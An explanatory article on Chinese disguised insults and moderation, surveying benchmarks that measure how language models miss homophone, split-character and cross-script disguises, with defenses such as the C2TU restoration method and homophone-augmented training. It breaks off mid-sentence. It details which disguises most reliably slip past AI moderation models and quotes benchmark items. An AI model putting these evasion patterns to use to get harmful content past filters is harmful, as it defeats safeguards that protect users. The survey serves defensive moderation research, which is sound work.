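Readers might recover disguised insults more or less often than the words in this test. An insult may make up most of a short comment, leaving little context for guessing it. But writers usually pick substitutes they expect others to recognize, while software chose the ones tested here. Many insults are also common words, which makes them easier to guess than a name from an old news story.

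Knowledge of the topic mattered too. Only three posts were difficult for two of their three readers. One was a reply separated from the rest of its thread, and the other two were about events from nearly two years earlier. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues also put the original and altered posts on Weibo. Among the posts that the site removed, the altered ones lasted about three times as long as the originals (3.94 hours against 1.3), although similar shares of both had disappeared after 48 hours.

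### Readers who miss the meaning

These studies mostly tested young, educated native readers. The direct tests of disguised text also used only a few annotators or participants who had been told what to look for. People who read Chinese less well, or who don't expect a disguise, would probably recover fewer words.

People can also recover the original characters and still miss the insult. The characters in 普信男 stand for "ordinary", "confident" and "man". A reader who recovers 普信男 from 谱言喃 but has never seen the term may not realize how contemptuous it is. In the Hunan experiment, the less experienced pupils missed about one internet word in twenty, even though Chen and colleagues had mostly chosen words that pupils at that level knew well. Many more people would presumably not understand newer slang, or slang from a single fan community.

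Almost no one can recover the intended meaning of some disguises, such as the coded review about ginger and ginseng or the extreme splitting of 小肚鸡肠 ("narrow-minded"). None of these studies measured how often people miss a disguised insult when reading a real comment section.

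## How language models fail on disguised words

A language model can go wrong on a disguised word in three places. It can misread the characters, fail to recover the original word from them, or recover the word and still misjudge the post. Take 口那来的傻木不, one of the altered posts that Wang and colleagues used in *SinoGlyphBench*:

- Reading: the model has to register the seven characters as they stand.
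- Recovery: it has to join 口那 into 哪 and 木不 into 杯, then connect 傻杯 (shǎbēi, "silly cup") with the coarser insult it stands for.
- Judgment: it has to decide that "where did this idiot come from?" is abuse.

Reading typed text should be the easy part for a model, because it receives the exact characters. Reading text in a picture is harder.

Models are worse at recovering disguised words than their knowledge of pronunciation would suggest. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) replaced the characters of common four-character idioms with exact homophones. For example, 人杰地灵 (rénjié dìlíng, praise for a place that produces outstanding people) became the meaningless 仁截帝聆. It asked models to name the original idiom, and also tested the two steps separately by asking them to write the pinyin of the altered string and to name an idiom from its pinyin.

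| Model | Altered string to pinyin | Pinyin to idiom | Altered string to idiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.5% | 95.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 94.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.6% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |

GPT-4o found 62% of the idioms, but it should have found about 94% (0.996 × 0.946) if it had gone through the pinyin every time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, did nearly as well as the three students who took the test for comparison. Yue and colleagues conclude that these models have only weak direct links between words that sound alike, and do better when they spell out the sound first.

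In a test on harmless puns in full sentences, GPT-4o identified the punning word 97.6% of the time but recovered the word it stood for only 71.2% of the time. A moderation model could likewise detect that 辣鸡 ("spicy chicken") is out of place in an argument without recovering the intended word, 垃圾 ("rubbish").

Identifying toxic posts would be hard even if everyone used standard spelling. After converting 辣鸡 to 垃圾 ("rubbish"), a model still has to determine whether the writer is insulting a person, reviewing a restaurant or referring to actual rubbish. Ren and colleagues add that the same sentence can express very different feelings on Weibo, Douyin and the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

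Most tests record only the final verdict, so a miss could come from any of the three. A correct verdict doesn't prove that the model succeeded at all three, because it may flag a post for its angry tone without recovering the insult.

### Disguises made by software

*ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of models on 4,582 sentences, half of them offensive. Software replaced about 30% of the characters with homophones or emoji. The test scored models by macro F1, the average of the F1 for offensive sentences and the F1 for harmless ones. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.796 on the plain sentences, 0.727 with homophones and 0.754 with emoji. The drops may be modest because the software replaced any word it found in a general dictionary, which would leave some of the insults unchanged.

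GPT-4o sometimes explained sentences less accurately than it classified them. It correctly flagged a sentence boasting of having reported and berated someone, but explained part of it as a reference to domestic violence. Another sentence used 奇趣蛋 (qíqùdàn), the name of a chocolate egg with a toy inside, as a slur for overweight women, and GPT-4o described this as a joke about the toy. The slur was spelled normally, so restoring altered characters wouldn't have helped.

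In a broader test, Yang and colleagues gave nine models the toxic sentences from CNTP, first as written and then in each of the eight disguised forms. The table shows the detection rate, or recall. The last column averages all nine models: the three shown, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4-Air, Qwen2.5-7B, Yi-1.5-9B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Form of the insult | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Qwen-turbo | Average of nine |
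|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 83.05% | 81.29% | 90.63% | 86.2% |
| Traditional characters | 82.35% | 93.68% | 94.86% | 89.7% |
| Full pinyin | 74.45% | 88.55% | 93.96% | 79.4% |
| Shuffled characters | 63.81% | 79.45% | 89.93% | 77.5% |
| Emoji | 59.42% | 73.26% | 90.20% | 73.6% |
| Character splitting | 56.00% | 74.20% | 83.04% | 69.4% |
| Similar-looking characters | 59.59% | 66.51% | 85.86% | 69.3% |
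| Pinyin initials | 41.68% | 55.73% | 79.11% | 56.5% |
| Homophones | 38.95% | 48.99% | 68.10% | 51.3% |

Homophones lowered detection the most for every model except Qwen2.5-7B, which did slightly worse on initials. DeepSeek-V3's detection rate on homophones fell by more than half. According to the paper's text, all the scores for homophones and initials are below 60%, but its table shows Qwen-turbo and Yi-1.5-9B above 60% on both. Initials were hard for both people and models, but people had rated homophones among the easiest disguises to read, so the gap between readers and models is widest for homophones.

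Traditional characters do little to hide insults from these models. Seven of the nine detected more insults in traditional characters than in the original spelling, and the largest drop, for Qwen2.5-7B, was about six points. A sudden switch of script may itself make a sentence look suspicious. If so, some of the gain comes from flagging odd text, which raises the detection rate with no penalty for false alarms because the rate leaves out harmless sentences.

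In some of the sentences it missed, GPT-4o clearly failed to recover the original word. One sentence calls a man a 韩箭 (hánjiàn, "Korean arrow"), which sounds like 汉奸 (hànjiān, "traitor"), and GPT-4o found nothing toxic in it. Another mocks a man as a 谱言喃, the disguised form of the insult for someone who thinks too highly of himself, and adds that he talks as if he knew it all. GPT-4o described this as praise for a clear and persuasive speaker.

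The results also depend heavily on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked in English instead of Chinese, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 81% to 77% for plain insults and from 49% to 21% for homophones. When they shortened the Chinese instructions, Qwen-turbo lost its lead. Its rate fell from 68% to 26% for homophones and from 95% to 54% for traditional characters, so the shorter instructions seem to have made the model more lenient in general. Small differences between models in the table therefore don't mean much.

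### Real posts from Xiaohongshu

Software picks substitutes by rule, while people choose ones they find funny or hope will get past moderation. Guo and colleagues tested seven models on the 500 user-written posts in PCR-ToxiCN. Half of the posts are harmless, so the results include false alarms as well as misses. The researchers told the models that a post might contain homophones. For five of the models, they also tried step-by-step prompting, in which the model must write out its analysis before giving a verdict.

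| Model | Misses (of 250) | False alarms (of 250) | F1 | F1, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 114 | 19 | 0.672 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 107 | 34 | 0.670 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 104 | 38 | 0.662 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 119 | 37 | 0.627 | 0.545 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 132 | 16 | 0.615 | 0.562 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 | 0.597 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 145 | 21 | 0.559 | 0.510 |

Even the best model, o3-mini, missed 46% of the offensive posts. GPT-4o missed 56%, close to the 51% of homophones it missed in CNTP. GPT-4o hardly ever flagged harmless wordplay, so an operator could trust most of its flags.

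Guo and colleagues break down results by type of disguise for four models, and all four did worst on posts that replaced characters with other characters. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, had an F1 of 0.574 on these posts, compared with 0.741 for digits, 0.875 for mixtures and 0.891 for letters. The figures for digits and mixtures are uncertain because each is based on about 30 posts.

Letters were the easiest type for all four models, which seems to contradict the low scores for initials in CNTP. This may be because Yang and colleagues' software turned any insult into initials, even when people rarely abbreviate it, producing forms such as "bz". The letters in PCR-ToxiCN include common abbreviations such as "sb", which probably appear many times in the models' training data. Chinese characters have far more possible substitutes, and these substitutes often form ordinary words.

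The post 这大厦避风了 (zhè dàshà bìfēng le, "this building is sheltered from the wind") sounds like "this idiot has gone crazy". The disguise also moves the boundaries between words. The coarse word for an idiot is in the middle two syllables, shà and bì, which in the harmless reading belong to two different words, 大厦 ("building") and 避风 ("sheltered from the wind"). If a model splits the sentence into those words, none of them looks odd.

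### When step-by-step prompting backfires

Step-by-step prompting, which often helps models with arithmetic and logic, didn't lead them to sound out the sentence about the building. GPT-4o classified the sentence as an ordinary description that attacked nobody and contained no offensive homophones. Qwen2.5-32B described it as an objective fact about a building. Guo and colleagues conclude that the method made the models follow the instructions more systematically but didn't help them find the intended meaning.

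The counts suggest that it also made some models less likely to flag posts at all. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 133 posts instead of 184, with misses rising from 104 to 132 and false alarms falling from 38 to 15. A disguised insult contains little literal evidence of abuse, so a model that has to justify a flag from the visible words will tend not to flag the post.

The choice of steps matters. In CNTP, Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to look for signs of hostility, restore any disguised words, and then judge the result. Its detection rate rose from 59% to 97% for split characters, from 51% to 94% for initials and from 73% to 94% for emoji, while its false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 3.2%. The prompt also explained the tricks and gave several examples, so the improvement can't be attributed to the steps alone. People who checked the model's answers found that it had still misinterpreted 48%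 of the split characters and 39% of the initials.

o3-mini and QwQ-32B, whose developers trained them to reason before answering, had the two highest scores in PCR-ToxiCN. That fits the *Phun-Bench* results, but the lead over Qwen2.5-72B was tiny. In CNTP, o3-mini caught only 49% of the homophones, about the same as GPT-4o. Reasoning probably helps only when it includes the sound of the text.

### The same post with and without the disguise

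PCR-ToxiCN does not include plainly spelled versions of its posts, so a model might have missed some of the insults even without the disguise. Wang and colleagues designed *SinoGlyphBench* to separate the effect of the disguise from the difficulty of the post. They gave each model the same post in its original form and an altered form, with the same instructions, and compared the verdicts. The alterations were character splitting and cross-script substitution.

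Each post appears in four versions: the original, one with only the key words altered, one with only the rest of the sentence altered, and one with both altered. The key words determine how the post is classified, such as an insult (傻杯 in 哪来的傻杯) or the group it targets. Models had to choose one of four labels: hostile (an attack on a social group), abusive (an attack on a person), benign, and unclear without more context. Hostile and abusive count as toxic.

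The 12 models, which include GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, are newer than those in the earlier tests. Across 176,916 comparisons based on 980 posts, altering the posts raised the share of toxic posts that the models missed by 6.1 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 4.7. When a model had labelled the original correctly, it also labelled the altered version correctly 75.7% of the time.

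Accuracy over the four labels fell by only 5.0 points, from 50.3% on the originals to 45.3% on the altered versions, even though the models lost 24.3% of their correct decisions. The paper's results for each label show that these losses, which made up 12.2% of all decisions, were partly offset by another 7.2% that the models got wrong on the originals but right on the altered versions. Some of the changes in both directions may be ordinary inconsistency, since a model can give different answers to slightly different versions of a text even when the meaning is clear.

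Confusing "hostile" with "abusive" also counts as an error, so the low starting accuracy doesn't mean that the models missed half the toxic posts. Some original posts already contained words disguised by sound, such as 傻杯. If a model missed such a post, disguising it further couldn't add a miss, so the rise in misses might be larger for insults that start out in plain spelling.

Leniency is only part of the problem, because the models also raised more false alarms. Their accuracy on benign posts fell from 89.4% to 78.3%. About half of that loss came from calling them toxic, and most of the rest came from calling them unclear.

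### Altering the key words or the context

Altering the key words did more harm than altering the rest of the sentence, and altering both was worst:

| Part altered | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Key words only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Context only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

The number of changed characters doesn't fully explain the gap between key words and context. Wang and colleagues chose posts with similar numbers of alterable characters in the two parts, and in a stricter set of 157 posts the numbers were equal. Adjusting for the share of characters altered reduced the gap only from 2.0 to 1.8 points.

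The models lost 18% of their correct decisions even when the key words were spelled normally and only the context was altered. Odd spellings in the context also raised the false-alarm rate by 4.8 points, almost as much as odd spellings in the key words did (5.1 points). The models seem to react partly to odd spelling itself, wherever it occurs.

When both parts were altered, misses rose by 12.5 points, about four times the average rise when only one part was altered. This suggests that models, like people, use the context to guess a damaged word, which is harder when the context is damaged too. Most of the published examples disguise only the insult, so the model can still use the context to guess it.

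### Text and pictures

A picture of the post might help a model recognize a disguised word, because カロ looks like 加 even though their code numbers are unrelated. Ten of the 12 models accept images, so Wang and colleagues also gave those ten the posts as images of black text on a white background. The table shows the share of correct decisions that the ten models kept, averaged over the three altered versions of the 157 posts in the stricter set.

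| Input | Character splitting | Cross-script substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 82.6% | 76.1% |
| Image | 78.1% | 80.7% |

Images helped with cross-script substitution but made splitting harder to handle. In text, a split character leaves Chinese components that are familiar to the model, while the katakana in カロ have no obvious connection with "add". In an image, カロ looks much like the original character, but 木不 still looks like two separate characters, and the model can also misread them.

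The font also affected how well two Intern models from a Chinese laboratory performed. When both parts of the post were altered, switching to a serif font meant that the share of correct decisions they kept fell from 62.6% to 56.0% for splitting but rose from 64.3% to 68.4% for cross-script substitution. A platform that converted all its comments to pictures would need extra computation and might see no overall benefit.

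The averages hide large differences between models. These are the shares of correct decisions kept when both the key words and the context were altered:

| Model | Splitting, text | Cross-script, text | Splitting, image | Cross-script, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 85.4% | 93.1% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
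| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% | 71.2% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 55.9% | 72.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% | 57.6% | 52.5% |

Splitting characters in text barely affected Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose accuracy was 67.2% on the originals and 66.9% on the fully altered versions, so some language models can evidently handle split characters. Each figure rests on only about 100 correct decisions, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but the gap between the Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far too large to be chance.

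### Where the newer models went wrong

*SinoGlyphBench* also provides the only direct evidence here on the three points of failure. Each model had to copy the visible text, reconstruct the author's intended message, and then give a label. Wang and colleagues checked the answers in that order and recorded the first error. To allow for small differences, they accepted a copy that was at least 85% similar to the input and a reconstructed message at least 70% similar to the original.

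| Result | Share of answers | Range with looser or stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the text | 24.8% | 16.7–33.8% |
| Failed to recover the message | 12.0% | 9.6–14.6% |
| Recovered the message but chose the wrong label | 32.8% | 26.5–38.9% |
| All correct | 30.4% | 25.1–34.8% |

Some of GPT-5.5's errors illustrate these categories. In a picture of a post about 分娩体验 ("the experience of childbirth"), the model misread 马佥, the split form of 验 (yàn), as 马金. It then recovered a message beginning 分娩本来 ("childbirth is inherently"), so the reading error caused a recovery error. In a typed post that split 娘 (niáng, "young woman") into 女良, GPT-5.5 copied the characters correctly but recovered a different phrase and labelled the hostile post benign.

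The third example, which counts as an error of judgment, mocks the vocabulary of feminists. 女权 ("feminism") appears as 女木又, and GPT-5.5's "recovered" message still contains 女木又 and two other split characters. The recovered message passed the 70% test because the rest of the sentence was right. So some errors in the judgment row are really failures to recover the key word.

The reading errors may be inflated too. Models were instructed to copy the text without correcting it, so a model that wrote 女权 for 女木又 at this stage would have a less exact copy even though it was closer to the right answer. This may help explain why 45.3% of answers had the right label but only 30.4% were correct throughout, with a copy and a recovered message that also passed the similarity test.

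The large share of judgment errors shows that the models would still make moderation mistakes even if they restored every disguised word correctly. It doesn't show that disguises mainly affect judgment, since the models also mislabelled about half the originals. Even the two people who labelled the posts often disagreed.

### Newer models and ordinary posts

Recovery has improved quickly in the newest models tested. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RiskChainBench*, wrote 600 messages that direct readers to a website, the kind of post that advertises gambling or fraud, and had software disguise each in six ways. The methods included homophones, similar-looking characters, character splitting and stray emoji codes. Ten models had to restore the message, its purpose and the web address. These are the results for seven of them:

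| Model | Character error rate | Address correct | Everything correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1% | 94.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 95.2% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 92.9% | 65.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.6% | 84.6% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 73.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 11.8% | 39.1% | 25.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.2% | 35.2% | 16.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol got about one character in 90 wrong, compared with about one in six for GPT-5.2, an earlier model from the same company. Qwen3.6-Plus, which did well in *SinoGlyphBench*, did poorly here, perhaps because errors that make a web address unusable don't always change a moderation verdict. The test uses invented messages and doesn't require models to decide whether anything is toxic, so it doesn't measure their judgment. But recovery rates from GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 are clearly out of date as a guide to what a good model can do.

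These tests don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better still. But a platform may not be able to afford such a model for every comment, so the results for smaller and older models could better reflect what it runs.

The tests also used general-purpose models on single posts, without the rest of a platform's moderation system. Bilibili's matching by pinyin and shape might catch a spelling that its classifiers miss. Platforms can also use replies, user reports and a commenter's earlier posts, or train their own models on recent violations, as Kuaishou does. But Guo and colleagues left out posts that were unclear without their context, which a platform can't do. A deployed system's error rates could therefore be higher or lower than those in any of these tests.

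The tests also don't measure how many real posts contain disguised words, because the researchers deliberately collected or created the disguised examples. In one of the few counts, Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of American restaurants on Google Maps and found coded language in 19 (0.35%), not all of it hostile. The rate may be very different in a heated argument on a Chinese platform such as Weibo.

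If coded reviews are rare, even a fairly good detector would be hard to use. In Wan and colleagues' test, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, found 79% of the coded reviews, and 77% of the reviews it flagged were coded. But 900 of the 7,744 reviews in their collection are coded, a far higher proportion than in the restaurant sample. If the scores cover the whole collection, the model wrongly flagged about 3% of the ordinary reviews. If only 0.35% of reviews were coded, it would flag about 337 of every 10,000 reviews, and only 28 of those would be coded.

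## Restoring the word and training the classifier

A platform can restore disguised words to their original form before moderating the text, or it can train its classifier to recognize abuse in altered spelling. Given 你真辣鸡 ("you're really spicy chicken"), a restoration program would produce 你真垃圾 ("you're really rubbish"), while the retrained classifier would flag the post as written. Restoration shows a human reviewer the program's guess at the intended word, but it usually works only for words already on the program's list. A classifier needs no word list, but its mistakes are harder to trace, and the wrong training can make it flag harmless posts.

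### Why spelling correction fits poorly

Restoring the original word is similar to correcting spelling, and Chinese software for that already exists. One such program, SCOPE, builds on BERT, a small language model trained to fill in missing words, and adds training in predicting how characters sound. Ma and colleagues trained a copy of SCOPE that reached an F1 of 0.78 for correcting characters on an ordinary spelling test, but only 0.02 on the homophone sentences in ToxiCloakCN.

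Part of the reason is that disguises, unlike typos, are deliberate. A typo often leaves a string that makes no sense, which a program can detect, but 辣鸡 is a correctly spelled word, so there may be nothing to correct. Spelling programs also learn from fairly standard prose, and abusive posts are unusual text even when every word is spelled normally. A program trained this way may therefore reject the insult even if it is one of its candidate corrections.

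Further training on about 2,800 posts, most of which contained toxic words disguised by software, raised SCOPE's score only to 0.12. Ma and colleagues think the model memorized the particular substitutions in those posts, which would help little against a writer who picks a different character from the keyboard menu.

### How C2TU restores a word

Ma and colleagues' own program, C2TU, uses existing language models without any further training. It works as follows:

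1. It starts from a list of toxic words in their original spelling. The list published with the ToxiCN collection also contained common disguises such as 辣鸡, so the researchers changed these back by hand and removed the duplicates, which left 387 words.
2. It uses the homophone graph to match strings in the post with listed words, such as 辣鸡 with 垃圾.
3. For each match, a language model calculates the probability of the sentence as typed and the probability of the same sentence with the toxic word.
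4. If any replacement would make the sentence more probable, C2TU makes the one with the largest gain. It then recalculates the remaining matches and repeats the process until no replacement would help.

The repetition matters because each restored word changes the context for the others. In a post that contains both 辣鸡 and 废五 (a disguise of 废物, "good-for-nothing"), restoring 辣鸡 to 垃圾 makes the sentence more obviously hostile, which makes 废物 more probable. Ma and colleagues restored fewer sentences correctly when they made all the promising replacements at once.

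It also adds computation. A post with ten matches could need 10 + 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 55 comparisons, though most would need far fewer because the process stops early. Each comparison takes fairly little computation because the model only scores existing text. In Ma and colleagues' tests, C2TU ran faster than methods that used the same family of model to generate a corrected sentence.

### Comparing whole sentences

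To choose between 辣鸡 and 垃圾, the program compares how well each fits the text on both sides. BERT can measure this fit by hiding one character of the word at a time and estimating its probability from the rest of the sentence. It then averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the word's characters.

Most large language models instead predict each token from the tokens before it, so the probability they give for a word ignores whatever follows. C2TU gets around this by comparing whole sentences. Let *w* be the word in the post and *t* the toxic word, with A as the text before it and B as the text after it. By the definition of conditional probability:

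P(*w*, given A and B) = P(A*w*B) ÷ P(A…B)

P(*t*, given A and B) = P(A*t*B) ÷ P(A…B)

P(A…B) is the probability of a sentence that begins with A and ends with B, with any string of the right length in between. It would be very hard to calculate, because the model would have to add up every possible string. But it is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. Taking logarithms, which turn division into subtraction, gives:

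log P(*w*, given A and B) − log P(*t*, given A and B) = log P(A*w*B) − log P(A*t*B)

The left side is the difference between the two words in context. The right side depends only on the probabilities of two complete sentences, which a model can calculate by multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If the result is negative, the toxic word fits better.

Take an insult from a game, 你真辣鸡，别玩了 ("you're really spicy chicken, stop playing"), and a restaurant review, 这家的辣鸡很好吃 ("this place's spicy chicken is delicious"). The probabilities in this table are invented:

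| | Insult with 辣鸡 | Insult with 垃圾 | Review with 辣鸡 | Review with 垃圾 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Word, given the opening | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Rest, given everything before it | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |
| Whole sentence | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The insult is 200 times more probable with 垃圾 than with 辣鸡, a difference of −5.3 in natural logarithms, so C2TU restores the toxic word. The review is 500 times more probable with 辣鸡, a difference of +6.2, so C2TU leaves the review unchanged.

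A program that read only the review's opening would wrongly choose 垃圾, because the invented figures make it four times as likely as 辣鸡 after "this place's". Only the word "delicious" reverses the result. When Ma and colleagues tested a version of C2TU that ignored the text after the word being checked, it restored clearly fewer sentences correctly.

The equation is exact, but it only compares how well the two words fit, not how often people disguise a word. If someone answers a question about dinner with just 辣鸡, and the program is given only that reply, it has no context to use. 垃圾 is the more common word, so C2TU would probably turn the answer into an insult. Giving the model the question as well should help.

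### How well restoration works

Ma and colleagues scored each program on whole sentences from ToxiCloakCN. A sentence counted as correct only if the program restored every disguised character and changed nothing else.

| Method | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every match, with no likelihood step | 0.03 | 6.4% |
| SCOPE | 0.06 | 31.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked to correct the text | 0.16 | 25.0% |
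| SCOPE, after further training | 0.27 | 47.4% |
| Simple-CSC, a spelling corrector based on a large language model | 0.41 | 63.6% |
| C2TU with BERT | 0.59 | 74.4% |
| C2TU with Baichuan2-7B | 0.70 | 81.4% |

The likelihood step accounts for most of the program's precision. Without it, only 9.74% of the characters the program changed were correct restorations. With the step, using Baichuan2, an open model from 2023, 90.41% were correct. The step also reduced the share of all test characters that were wrongly changed from almost 19%, or five or six in a 30-character post, to 0.18%, or about one character in every 18 such posts.

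However, this lowered recall from 77.83% to 64.13%, so C2TU left more than a third of the disguised characters unrestored or restored them wrongly. Even replacing every match didn't bring recall to 100%, partly because several toxic words can match the same string and the program may pick the wrong one.

The figure of 9.74% also depends heavily on the word list. On posts from another collection, COLD, with a list of only 115 words, replacing every match gave a precision of 85.77%, which the likelihood step raised to 99.70%. Ma and colleagues note that single-character entries cause the most false matches, because every homophone of the character becomes a candidate. An operator could probably avoid many of these matches by leaving such entries out.

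Some outputs that were scored as errors were correct. In one ToxiCloakCN sentence, a user had already written 喃蛮 for 南蛮 (nánmán, an old word for southern "barbarians"), and the test software then altered it again to 喃满. C2TU restored 南蛮, but this was marked wrong because the answer key had the user's disguised form, 喃蛮. Three people checked 200 outputs and found no disguise left in 89% of those from C2TU with Baichuan2, compared with 77% for Simple-CSC. They judged only whether any disguise remained, not whether a program had changed harmless words.

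Other errors are real, as when software disguised 女生 (nǚshēng, "girl") as 女省 and C2TU restored it as 女性 (nǚxìng, "woman"), because the graph links 省 to both 生 and 性. Neither word is an insult. The COLD list consists of keywords its makers used to search for posts about race, gender and region, so it evidently includes neutral names for groups. Correctly restoring a word on COLD therefore does not always reveal an abusive one.

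The COLD test was also easier than real moderation. Ma and colleagues created the disguises by swapping homophones into words from the same list that C2TU searched, so every word it had to find was already on its list. They also did not test whether restoration improves moderation, and the models in *SinoGlyphBench* often chose the wrong label even after recovering the message.

### Look-alikes and new slang

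The method can also restore words disguised with similar-looking characters. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing the homophone graph with one that links look-alikes, keeping everything else the same. C2TU with Baichuan2 scored 94.92% on whole sentences, against 67.86% for Simple-CSC. These figures appear to be accuracy. If so, look-alikes were easier to restore than homophones (81.4%), which may be because a character has fewer look-alikes than homophones, leaving fewer candidates to reject. However, this was only a supplementary test, and an easy one if the disguises came from the same list of similar characters as the graph.

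The method doesn't cover split characters, emoji or English words that stand for a Chinese sound. Ma and colleagues leave these to future work, but an operator could add separate programs for them. For example, a dictionary lookup could propose 垃 for 土立, and the likelihood step could then determine whether to accept the replacement.

New slang is a more basic problem. If 普信男, an insult for a man who thinks too highly of himself, is not on the list, C2TU will not look for any disguised form of it. Ren and colleagues describe new taboo words and variants constantly appearing on the Chinese internet, which makes any fixed list hard to keep current.

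The list is easier to maintain than a keyword filter's, because one entry covers every spelling that the graph allows. The graph should rarely need changes, because characters' pronunciations are fairly stable. An operator could build it once for all 20,992 characters in the main Unicode block. Using this larger graph lowered the whole-sentence F1 only from 0.70 to 0.68.

A newer language model doesn't necessarily help. C2TU scored 0.67 with Qwen3.5-7B, a later model of similar size, and 0.70 with Baichuan2-7B.

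### Models that encode sound and shape

The other approach is to leave the post unchanged and improve the classifier. Researchers first tried to give models the information that character codes lack. A model like BERT represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training so that tokens with similar uses get similar numbers. 辣 and 垃 have different uses, so their embeddings aren't necessarily similar.

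*ChineseBERT* (2021) added two embeddings for each character. The glyph embedding represents the character's shape, based on pictures of it in several fonts. The pinyin embedding represents its pronunciation, which also helps with characters that have more than one pronunciation, such as 省. *ChineseBERT* improved results on general tasks such as reading comprehension and text classification, but it was not designed specifically for disguised words.

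A year later, *RoCBert* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022) addressed deliberate alterations directly. Its model also receives sound and shape, and is trained through contrastive learning to give a sentence and an altered copy similar representations. It did better than other models on five Chinese language tasks under three kinds of automatic attack, with no loss on unaltered text. It was also the best of the models tested at detecting toxic posts that people had altered by hand.

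Both models were built before general-purpose chat models became the usual choice for moderation research. Chat models mostly take ordinary tokens as input, so adding a pinyin or glyph embedding would mean changing the model and retraining it. Most later work has therefore changed the training examples or the prompt instead.

### Training on disguised posts

Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on posts that already contained homophones. They started with 10,000 posts from COLD and replaced words using their dictionary of keyboard suggestions, so that 蠢猪 (chǔnzhū, "stupid pig") might become 春竹 (chūnzhú, "spring bamboo"). They also rearranged some sentences for variety.

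Another program then compared each new sentence with the original and discarded any whose meaning had changed too much. People checked a sample of the remaining sentences by hand and found that about 96% had kept their meaning and tone.

The researchers set aside 3,000 of the altered posts for testing and combined the other 7,000 with 25,726 ordinary posts for training. The models learned to give a disguised sentence the same label as its original. The table shows accuracy for models trained on the ordinary posts alone and for the same models trained on both:

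| Model | Plain posts: ordinary training | Plain posts: with homophones | Disguised posts: ordinary training | Disguised posts: with homophones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.3% | 82.1% | 52.4% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 82.7% | 72.3% | 85.8% |
| BERT | 81.5% | 82.2% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| Chinese RoBERTa (a refined BERT) | 82.4% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 83.7% |

The paper's main result, a rise in Qwen2.5-7B's F1 on disguised posts from 0.653 to 0.876, probably overstates the gain. Each F1 score here describes one class of posts, either offensive or harmless. For the models with ordinary training, the precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with each other if that class makes up about 40% of the test posts. For the two Qwen models with homophone training, they are consistent only if it makes up about 60%. Most likely, the F1 scores are for offensive posts in the first case and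 harmless posts in the second. Recalculated for offensive posts, the new F1 would be about 0.83, still a large improvement.

Much of that improvement has little to do with homophones. Qwen2.5-7B also gained nine points on plain posts, and it started well behind BERT, a much smaller and older model. When Wu and colleagues left out the word replacements but kept the other steps, Qwen's accuracy on disguised posts still rose from 72.3% to 80.2%, more than half of the total gain. BERT and Chinese RoBERTa, which were already better at the basic task, gained only about two points on disguised posts, which may be a better estimate of how much the homophones add on this test.

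A test on ToxiCloakCN gives stronger evidence for the method, because different software made the disguises and the scores on plain sentences hardly changed. Homophone training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.624 to 0.725 on disguised sentences, but only from 0.693 to 0.701 on plain ones. Mistral, a French model, improved from 0.547 to 0.718 on disguised sentences.

After training, all six models tested scored slightly higher on the disguised sentences than on the plain ones, even though a disguise should not make an insult easier to recognize. The models may have learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of abuse, which would help on this test but could hurt people who use wordplay for fun.

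The examples also need updating as users invent new disguises. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a dictionary can't cover every substitution, especially informal ones and those based on characters with several pronunciations. An operator who finds a new disguise can add it to a list at once, but a classifier may need new labelled examples and another round of training.

### Adding pinyin or a warning to the prompt

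With a large language model, an operator can also change the prompt, which needs no training. Guo and colleagues converted each post in PCR-ToxiCN to pinyin without tones and gave the model both versions. 辣鸡 then comes with "la ji", exactly the same letters as for 垃圾. Xiao and colleagues had earlier judged pinyin to be of little use, but Guo and colleagues found a clear improvement:

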